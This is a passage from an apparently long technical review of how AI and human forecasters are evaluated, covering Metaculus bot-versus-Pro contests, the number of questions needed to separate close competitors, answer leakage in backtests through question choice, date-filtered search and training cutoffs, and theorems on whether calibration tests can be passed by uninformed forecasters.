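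Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison is demanding because it uses the market price on the day of the deadline, ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better than the market: Cassi's system, by 0.022 on the Brier score, and the superforecasters, by 0.017. Chance could easily produce two such results among so many entries, but luck is a less convincing explanation here because other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests. There is some evidence that both add information to the market price, but hardly any that one adds more than the other.

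The index can also change when no forecasts have changed, because the leaderboard rescales everyone's score as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August for this reason, while their advantage over the market on the underlying questions stayed the same.

### Metaculus: the shrinking lead of the professionals

Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots forecast the same new questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", had three days to answer each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, but a bot could still find a public market on the same event. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that the selection wouldn't favor bots that got lucky against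 the Pros. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros give an event a probability of 0.80 and the bots give it 0.72, the bots score −10.5 if it happens and +33.6 if it doesn't.

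| Contest | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

Metaculus calculated that if the Pros and the bots were equally good, a lead at least as large as the Pros' in the second quarter of 2025 would arise by chance with a probability of 0.00001. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%.

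The p-value in the Wilson report on the summer contest means that if bots and Pros were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 in either direction would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. The 93.5% is not the probability that they are equally good. A large p-value can come from a small true difference, too little data, or both.

The confidence interval for spring 2026 excluded a lead for the Pros anywhere near the 20 points of a year earlier, but it included leads of 4 points for the Pros and 2 for the bots. To claim that the teams are equal, an examiner should decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. The spring contest passes this test with a limit of 5 points either way but fails with a limit of 2.

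By this standard, the summer contest may be weaker evidence of equality than the spring one, although its score is closer to zero. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, it implies an interval from roughly −6.6 to 6.1, which would extend beyond even the 5-point limit.

The result also applies only to teams. When Metaculus ranked the spring participants individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The bot team did better than expected from its members' rankings, probably because taking the median cancels some of their individual mistakes.

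### How many questions separate close competitors

Small differences in forecasting skill take many questions to detect. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, 0.7, and a rival always says 0.6. The better forecaster leads by 0.01 per question on average, but on any one question it leads by 0.07 or trails by 0.13. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times the average lead.

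For an 80% chance of detecting a true average lead *g* at the usual 5% significance level, when single questions vary with standard deviation *s*, the number of independent questions needed is about:

*n* = (2.8 × *s*/*g*)²

| Rival's error in probability | Average lead in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 165 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 2,600 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

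Halving the rival's error quadruples the number of questions.

The same formula applies to the real contests. The spring Metaculus contest had 99 shared questions, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, detecting it would take about 1,650 questions. In WorldCup Arena, Claude finished 22 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the match questions, with an interval from 49 points behind to 94 ahead. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 2,200 matches, or more than 20 World Cups.

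ForecastBench has thousands of resolved market questions for its AI systems but only 57 for the superforecasters. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters is about 0.005 on the adjusted Brier score. To detect a difference that small, the superforecasters would need to have forecast about 1,500 resolved questions, even if the AI score were known exactly. The last human round had 90 market questions, so another round of that size could reveal a large gap but probably not a small one.

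The same caution applies to individual rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus Cup in which people took the first two places and an AI took third. A contest with about fifty questions has an 80% chance of separating the two forecasters in the example above only if the rival's error is about 0.36. Offering prizes only for the top places may also encourage participants to take risks instead of reporting honest probabilities.

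These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Forecasts about the same team or the same election tend to fail together, so the true requirements are often higher.

Good design can reduce the number of matches needed. Schröder and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from web search with 104 matches, although none of the 21 differences between pairs of models was significant. They compared forecasts with and without search on the same matches and averaged over seven models and two prompts, which removed much of the noise. Showing that search helps models in general can therefore take far fewer matches than showing which of two similar models is better.

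### Why conditional questions are harder

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first. Before the World Cup, for example, an examiner could have asked who would win if Norway met Brazil in a knockout match. Such questions test more of a forecaster's understanding, because a good answer requires judging how the teams would compare in a match that may never happen. The answers are also harder to copy, because bookmakers don't offer odds on most unscheduled matches, though a forecaster could still estimate an answer from each team's odds of winning the tournament.

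The disadvantage is that most conditional questions never get an answer. The 48 teams can form 1,128 different pairs, of which 72 had group matches scheduled. An examiner could have asked for forecasts on the other 1,056 pairs, but the tournament had only 32 knockout matches, so at least 97% of those forecasts would have gone unscored. Telling close competitors apart already takes thousands of resolved questions, and here each resolved question would require more than 30 forecasts.

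Even the forecasts that do get scored don't quite measure the effect of changing something. Norway could meet Brazil in a knockout match only if both teams had done well enough to get there, so the forecaster should rate Norway more highly than if the organizers had scheduled the match for the first day. Similarly, a Freeciv civilization that becomes a republic on its own may already be richer than its rivals.

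## Leaked answers in tests on past events

Telling similar forecasters apart takes thousands of resolved questions. Few live contests produce that many, so researchers often use backtests, which test forecasters on past events. If the outcomes have leaked to the forecaster, a backtest works like a whole-context benchmark, and the system may score well only because it can find or remember the answer.

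*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways answers can leak into tests on past events: through the choice of questions, through searches restricted by date, and through training that runs past the stated cutoff.

### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021 somebody could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so an examiner running a backtest in 2025 could grade the question only if the answer was "no". A forecaster that knew the date of the test could infer the answer without knowing anything about the queen's health.

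Questions with distant deadlines can give away their answers. A set of questions resolved by January 2024 can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer is already "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one research dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Suppose a forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions but gets a perfect score of 0 on a tenth of the set by spotting these giveaways. Its average falls to 0.18, an improvement four times as large as Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Examiners can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the date of the test.

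### Daily Oracle

Questions written after an event can leak the answer through their wording. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into forecasting questions. A language model receives six articles a day and, for each, writes two true-or-false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions, each with three invented wrong options. It writes them as if the article had not yet appeared. Another pass removes questions that are vague, obvious or answerable before the article's date. Dai and colleagues tested models on 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from 2020 to 2024.

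The models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions over the five years, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice ones. Accuracy often fell faster after a model's training cutoff, but not always. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it, while its true-or-false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after.

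Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article each question was based on, which turned forecasting into reading comprehension. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on newer articles. Remembered answers can explain little of this decline, since the article supplied the answer in every case. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on older text handles newer language and topics less well. If so, scores can fall after a model's training cutoff even when no answers have leaked.

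To find out how much the wording of questions gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones. It saw no news articles, yet it answered over 80% of the binary questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. An appendix to the paper reports up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The best large model in Dai and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 64% of the true-or-false questions from 2024 right. Claude had not been trained on Daily Oracle questions as DeBERTa had, so the comparison shows how much the wording reveals but does not show that Claude used it.

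Like FutureSim's, Daily Oracle's questions favor events that happened, and they are often very specific. One asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this in October, and the sensible answer would have been "no". A forecaster that knows where the questions come from should say "yes". The test therefore rewards knowing how the questions are written and penalizes good judgment about how often such things happen. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

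Better question writing reduces the problem. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the process with a newer model and improved prompts, the small classifier's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. On questions that people had written in advance, where guessing would get 50%, its accuracy was only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, another forecasting site.

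### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the model search the web with a date filter that is supposed to hide later pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

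A correctly dated page can leak information too, because a present-day search engine ranks the old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A forecaster could infer from such results that something important would involve the institute.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. They took about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collected roughly 100 pages for each, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

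| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated or stated the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some site owners had updated pages without changing their dates. A missile database dated 2017 listed launches through 2023. In other cases the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. Omissions can also reveal an answer. A timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so the forecaster could infer that there had been none by 2024.

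El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, forecast 93 yes-or-no questions. Its average Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly indicated or stated the answer. Clean pages barely helped the model, but a researcher who compared only the first and last scores might have concluded that it was good at research. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 for having at least one page that stated the answer.

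Deleting pages that leak the answer does not fully fix the test. Before it was updated, a deleted page may have pointed toward the wrong answer, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that misleading evidence. Dated copies of pages, such as those in FutureSim's sandbox, preserve it. The search tool also needs to rank these copies without using later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or an older ranking model, though either may find worse material.

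### How reliable are training cutoffs?

A perfect archive doesn't help if the model learned the outcome during training. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't promise that the training data contained nothing later. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinCutBench* that the dates are also hard to compare because they vary in scope and definition. According to Paleka and colleagues, a date may cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Some developers later collect data on users' preferences, which can leak a little information about more recent events.

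Asking the model whether it has the answer is no more reliable. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff and responded that it had no information on when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November meeting, but the model's first response was clearly not reliable evidence that it couldn't produce the answer.

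In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in the quality of the answers.

| Model | Developer's cutoff, as Pęzik and colleagues list it | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
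| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

A drop in accuracy marks when a model's knowledge becomes thin, but the model may have read about later events, so backtesting gpt-oss-120b on events from October 2023 would be risky. Its answers averaged 0.72 out of 2 before the drop and 0.19 after it. Some of that 0.19 may come from lucky guesses, but some may come from knowledge. Li and colleagues' method is more useful here because it estimates both when accuracy starts to fall and when it reaches its lower level. It uses 200 new financial questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026.

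The safest approach is to ask only about events after the model's release date, because weights that are already public can't contain information about later events. A developer can still add news to the instructions that accompany a hosted model, though. Using the release date also leaves fewer questions, and a researcher testing a new model in its first week would have almost none.

### Why a before-and-after check can't find leaks

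Researchers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check where it should have found no leak. They gave five flagship models only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much its Brier score improved on the human crowd's in each half.

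Four of the five models failed the check. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period, had a gap of only 0.017. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. This suggests the documented cutoffs were roughly right, since a model with much later training data should have kept its advantage.

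Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, meaning that a model legitimately knows more about the months close to its cutoff and its knowledge then goes stale. The crowd may also have been harder to beat on the later questions. Neither explanation involves a leak, so if either is correct, the check gives false alarms.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve the problem. Call the score that a model would have earned without leaked answers its honest score. After the cutoff, the examiner observes the honest score directly. Before the cutoff, the examiner sees only:

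observed Brier score = honest Brier score − improvement from leaks

Recency can change the honest score on either side of the cutoff in any way. Suppose a model averages 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. These explanations fit equally well:

| Honest score before the cutoff | Improvement from leaks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | The model knew more about the earlier period |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Its honest performance never changed |
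| 0.25 | 0.10 | The earlier questions were harder, and leaks hid this |

The proof generalizes this table. The honest score could be anything from the observed 0.15 to the worst possible score, 1, so leaks could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't rule out any row. An honest score of 1 is absurd, since the forecaster would have to be certain and wrong every time. But even if we assume the honest forecasts were at least as good as always answering 0.5, the improvement from leaks could be anything from 0 to 0.10. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leaks.

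### Half a leak gives three quarters of the gain

A model need not remember an answer outright to benefit from a leak. It may have read articles that made the outcome seem more likely. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull toward the truth. If *p* is the honest forecast, *x* the outcome and *w* the fraction of the distance that the leak moves the forecast, then:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wx*

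The error shrinks to 1 − *w* of its former size, and the Brier score squares the error, so:

improvement = (*p* − *x*)² × (1 − (1 − *w*)²) = (*p* − *x*)² × *w*(2 − *w*)

A forecast of 0.4 made without leaked information has a Brier score of 0.36 if the event happened. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 0.7, lowers the score to 0.09. This improvement of 0.27 is 75% of what the model would have gained by knowing the outcome for certain.

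| Fraction of the way to the answer | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The exact percentages apply only to the Brier score. With the log score, moving from 0.4 to 0.7 would gain 61% of the maximum.

The formula also shows that leaks help most with outcomes to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability. If the model would have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 without the leak, complete knowledge improves the score by only 0.01. This is a problem for anyone using a backtest to look for understanding, because correct forecasts of surprising events seem to be the best evidence of a good model of the world, and they are also where a remembered answer would help most.

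The formula assumes that leaked information always points toward the truth, but a model might remember a false rumor, which would make its score worse.

### A known cutoff or a clean model

To measure a leak, the examiner needs information from outside the scores. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, each with its own assumption.

Examiners can use a model's known cutoff date to estimate the effect of leaks if they assume that performance without leaks changes gradually over time, while leaks stop abruptly at the cutoff. If a model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 to 0.16 in the months before its cutoff and then jumps to 0.19, the jump of 0.03 is the effect of leaks at that point. Estimating the effect on events a year earlier also requires an assumption about how performance without leaks changed over that year. The jump may understate the effect of leaks, because the web contains little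 text about events from the last days before a cutoff, and because some later events were practically decided before it.

The other control is a second, "clean" model that can't have learned any of the answers, typically an older one. Suppose the audited model's score worsens from 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.03 estimates the effect of recency and question difficulty. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated leak, so the audited model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17. The two models don't have to be equally good, but without leaks their scores must change by the same amount. A clean model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge might show no change, and the examiner would then attribute the full 0.05 to leaks.

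The same two researchers tried to block leaks in an earlier paper, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Their method splits a model's stated reasoning into claims, checks whether each depends on later information, and estimates how much those that do affected the forecast. A related system checks claims this way while the model is forecasting. But the leaked knowledge stays in the model and might still influence a probability without appearing in the stated reasons.

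### Testing the methods on planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on a leak they created. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 resolved forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other copy received the same documents with the outcomes removed. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

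Without any documents on a question, the two copies scored about the same. A single document improved the leaky copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents, the most tested, improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well, but it overestimated the leak on the hardest questions.

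The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one. The true improvement on the planted questions averaged 0.024, less than half the leaky copy's jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy learned to lean toward "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but made its later forecasts worse. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, including both the help with earlier forecasts and the harm to later ones.

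The experiment shows that the jump can reveal a leak, but not that it works better than the usual check. The simple difference between scores before and after the cutoff was 0.053 for the leaky copy and 0.001 for the clean one, so both would have been classified correctly by the usual check.

### Results on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the cutoffs of DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. They found no significant jump in any of the four. However, the smallest jumps the tests could reliably detect were between 0.053 and 0.111. The leak they had planted in the Qwen model produced a jump of 0.052, so all four tests could have missed a jump of that size.

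In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5, which they had chosen as a clean match before looking at the results. All five had done better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, one of them significantly. After the adjustment, none had a significant positive gap. Qwen3.5's estimated gap fell from 0.060 to 0.020. It was 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a poor match, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of clean model. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so answers to questions on both sides of July 2025 may have leaked, and the test would not detect an equal leak on both sides.

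Zhang and Stadie did find one sign of a leak when they compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made before the events, which ForecastBench keeps. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. At dates with no cutoff, the largest change in either direction was 0.048. The result is fairly convincing, but only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that the earlier comparison missed the leak partly because its comparison models had later cutoffs and might have learned the same answers.

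A signal located at December 2025 doesn't undermine GPT-5.5's results in FutureSim, where the questions resolved between January and March 2026. If anything, it mildly supports the cutoff that FutureSim relied on.

### What committing before the event rules out

In a backtest, commitment prevents a forecaster from changing its answer after the examiner reveals the outcome, but a model that has already been exposed to the outcome can still commit to it. In a live forecast, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so it can't have affected training data, web pages or search rankings. Zhang and Stadie therefore recommend live tests wherever researchers can wait for the answers, since leaked outcomes can't improve the results. Their clearest finding about a frontier forecaster also depended on saved live forecasts.

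Live forecasting can still leak answers through the choice of questions. Suppose an examiner asks in 2026 whether each of 100 events will happen by 2030, and publishes the scores after one year. Most of the questions with answers by then will be those where the event has happened. A forecaster that honestly gave each event a probability of 0.3 will score 0.49 on each event that happened, while one that said 0.9 for each will score 0.01 (lower is better). To prevent this, the examiner must choose the questions before the events and wait for each deadline before scoring, even if the event happens early. Live forecasters can also copy human predictions, as some of the World Cup models may have done.

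Answers can't leak into a live test because the events haven't happened yet, but a replay needs safeguards against leaks. Its designers need questions that they could have graded whichever way events went, dated copies of every source, a search tool that doesn't rank pages by their later importance, and a model whose training ended before the first event. If the model's cutoff is uncertain, they also need a clean reference and a stated margin of error. Replays are safer for comparing one model under two conditions, such as with and without new articles, because anything the model learned in training is available in both. Even this comparison can mislead, since new articles help less when the model has already learned the answer.

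## The forecaster who knows nothing and passes the test

Even if no answers leak, a forecaster that knows nothing about the events can sometimes pass a commit-then-reveal test. This can happen when the examiner grades forecasts pass or fail instead of comparing scores. In 1998, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published the first example, a method that produces calibrated forecasts for any sequence of wet and dry days without using meteorology.

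### Calibration by coin flip

A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can't guarantee that it will pass the test. An opponent who knew the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would then miss the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra's forecaster chooses partly at random, so the opponent must choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

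A simplified version uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. Suppose the examiner accepts the 25% forecasts if it rains on at most half of the days that get them, and the 75% forecasts if it rains on at least half of theirs. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

- excess = wet days minus half of all days, among days with a 25% forecast
- shortfall = half of all days minus wet days, among days with a 75% forecast

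If the excess is zero or less, the forecaster forecasts 25%. Otherwise, if the shortfall is zero or less, it forecasts 75%. If both totals are positive, it forecasts 75% with probability excess/(excess + shortfall), and 25% the rest of the time.

On day 1 the forecaster says 25% and it rains, so the excess is 0.5. On day 2 it says 75% and the day is dry, so the shortfall is also 0.5. On day 3 it therefore flips a fair coin. The sum of the squares of the two totals was 0.5 before day 3, and afterwards it is:

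| | Rain on day 3 | Dry on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The average over the coin flip is 0.75 in both columns, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The same is true on later days. If we count negative totals as zero, the sum of squares rises by at most 0.25 a day on average, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days it averages at most 2,500, so each total is typically no more than about 50 days, or 0.5% of the record. A forecaster can use the same method with finer forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and 25%, by randomizing between neighbors. The forecaster only keeps track of its own errors and never learns anything about the weather.

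### Sandroni's theorem

A test should usually pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and usually fail an uninformed one. *Can theories be tested?*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, calls these properties completeness and soundness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no test, calibration included, can have both if it ends after a fixed number of outcomes and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. If such a test rarely fails the true probabilities, whatever they are, then a forecaster who knows nothing has a strategy for passing it.

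*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) gives an exact statement for *n* yes-or-no outcomes. Let ε be a small number such as 0.05.

- A test *passes the truth* if, for every probability distribution *P* over the possible sequences, a forecaster who reports *P*'s probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε when *P* generates the outcomes.
- A forecaster *ignorantly passes* the test if, for every sequence of outcomes, it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

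The theorem is that for every test that passes the truth, some forecaster ignorantly passes it. The uncertainty in the definition of passing the truth comes from the outcomes, but in the definition of ignorantly passing it comes only from the forecaster's own coin flips, so the 95% chance of passing holds for every sequence of outcomes.

An ignorant forecaster can pass some tests without randomizing. Suppose a test covers ten days of yes-or-no outcomes, which makes 1,024 possible records. Forecasting 0.5 every day gives each record a probability of 1/1,024. The examiner fails anyone whose forecasts gave the actual record less than a twentieth of that, or 1/20,480. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time, because at most 1,024 records can fall below the cutoff and their probabilities add up to less than 5%. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 every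 day always passes, because 1/1,024 is above the cutoff.

### The proof as a game

The theorem follows from a game between the forecaster and an opponent. The forecaster picks a plan for what to forecast after every possible history, and the opponent picks a sequence of outcomes. The forecaster wins if the plan passes the test on that sequence. Both players may choose at random.

1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal its strategy first, as a distribution *P* over sequences. The forecaster can then report *P*'s probabilities. Because the test passes the truth, the forecaster wins with probability at least 1 − ε.
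2. This works for every *P*, so an opponent who goes first can't push the forecaster's chance of winning below 1 − ε.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if both players may randomize, neither is worse off for having to reveal its strategy first.
4. The forecaster can therefore go first too. It has a random mixture of plans, chosen before the first outcome, that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every sequence.

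In symbols, with the forecaster choosing a mixture on the left and a plan on the right:

max over mixtures of (min over sequences of P(pass)) = min over *P* of (max over plans of P(pass)) ≥ 1 − ε

Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem by Ky Fan. Von Neumann's theorem is enough for *n* yes-or-no outcomes, because plans that pass on the same subset of the 2ⁿ sequences are equivalent here, which leaves only finitely many to consider.

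The proof shows that a winning mixture exists but gives no practical way to find it. With 20 outcomes, there are more than a million possible sequences to consider. The forecaster also has to know the test. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) points out that strategic forecasts need only have the properties that the test checks, so they may fail a different test. An examiner could therefore keep the choice of test secret. But if the forecaster knows how likely the examiner is to pick each test, the same game argument shows that some mixture passes with an average probability of at least 1 − ε.

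### Restricting what the world can do

The theorem does not always apply when the examiner knows something about how the outcomes arise. Suppose the outcomes are 10,000 tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The examiner asks for a single forecast for all the tosses and accepts it if it is within 0.01 of the observed frequency of heads. Someone who knows the bias passes at least 95% of the time. But for any method of guessing, there is some bias for which the chance of passing is at most about 2%.

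The proof fails here at its first step. If the opponent picks the coin at random, the correct forecasts change as the tosses reveal its bias, but the examiner doesn't allow forecasts to change.

This examiner also fails an expert who knows the bias only roughly and refines the estimate during the test, as Laplace's rule does. To accept such experts, the examiner has to allow every "exchangeable" process, meaning one in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect a sequence's probability. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster can then once again pass any finite test, even if its own forecasts must follow an exchangeable process.

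They also construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but it needs an infinite record. The examiner learns the coin's bias from the long-run frequency and compares it with everything the forecaster initially believed about the bias, which can be recovered from the forecasts along the way. The test also requires the process to be exchangeable. Shmaya proved in 2008 that if the process is unrestricted, an ignorant forecaster can manipulate practically any test of forecasts against outcomes, however long the record. Wars and elections are not exchangeable, so the test is of little use for the questions in most forecasting benchmarks.

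### Forecasts for histories that did not happen

Olszewski and Sandroni instead give up Dawid's prequential principle. Their examiner asks for a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. For 20 yes-or-no outcomes, that means 1,048,575 probabilities. Two forecasters can get different results on such a test even if they issued identical forecasts. If Monday was wet, for example, their theories may still have differed on what would follow a dry Monday.

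The examiner lists certain sequences, such as all those that stay dry forever after some day. For each one, the examiner marks the sequences that match it up to some day and then depart from it, choosing days late enough that the forecaster's theory gives all the marked sequences together a probability of at most 1/2. The examiner repeats this with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The theory fails if the actual record is among the marked sequences every time, which has probability zero if the theory is true. But a forecaster who picks a theory at random can't protect itself against every record, because the examiner uses the same list for all theories, and the sets of sequences marked around a listed sequence for different theories overlap.

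The test requires an endless record. With a fixed number of outcomes, the game argument applies equally to complete theories, since a forecaster who knew *P* could announce all of *P*. The records on which ignorant forecasters fail may also be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that, for any finite list of processes that might generate the data, an ignorant forecaster can still be almost certain to pass the test, whichever process on the list generates the data.

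Asking about other histories is easier with an AI system than with a person. An examiner can give separate copies of a model different invented histories and compare their forecasts, though nobody could cover a million histories this way.

### Comparing rival forecasters

A forecaster who passes a calibration test may still do badly when compared with a better-informed one. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives a ten-day example in which each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An informed forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. It rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and one of the five with a 20% forecast, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Half of the ten days are wet, so a rival who always says 50% would be perfectly calibrated too.

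Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's "cross-calibration" test groups days by the combination of forecasts made and checks each group separately. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days when the informed forecaster says 80% and the rival says 50%, and on 20% of the days when the informed forecaster says 20% and the rival again says 50%. The informed forecaster is then right in both groups and the rival in neither. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) reports that Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever strategies the others use.

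Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the whole record. In the ten-day example, the informed forecaster's probability is about seven times the other's. After 100 days at the same rate, the ratio would be over 200 million. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that if one forecaster knows the true process, either the comparison identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the true probabilities.

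These guarantees hold only if one of the rivals is informed, which a comparison can't establish. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, the likelihood ratio favors the first by 135 to 1, though neither is right and a third forecaster who always said 50% would have beaten both. Their earlier paper, *On comparison of expert* (2017), proves that a comparison that never prefers the wrong forecaster to the right one must sometimes be inconclusive.

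### Making the test too hard to fake

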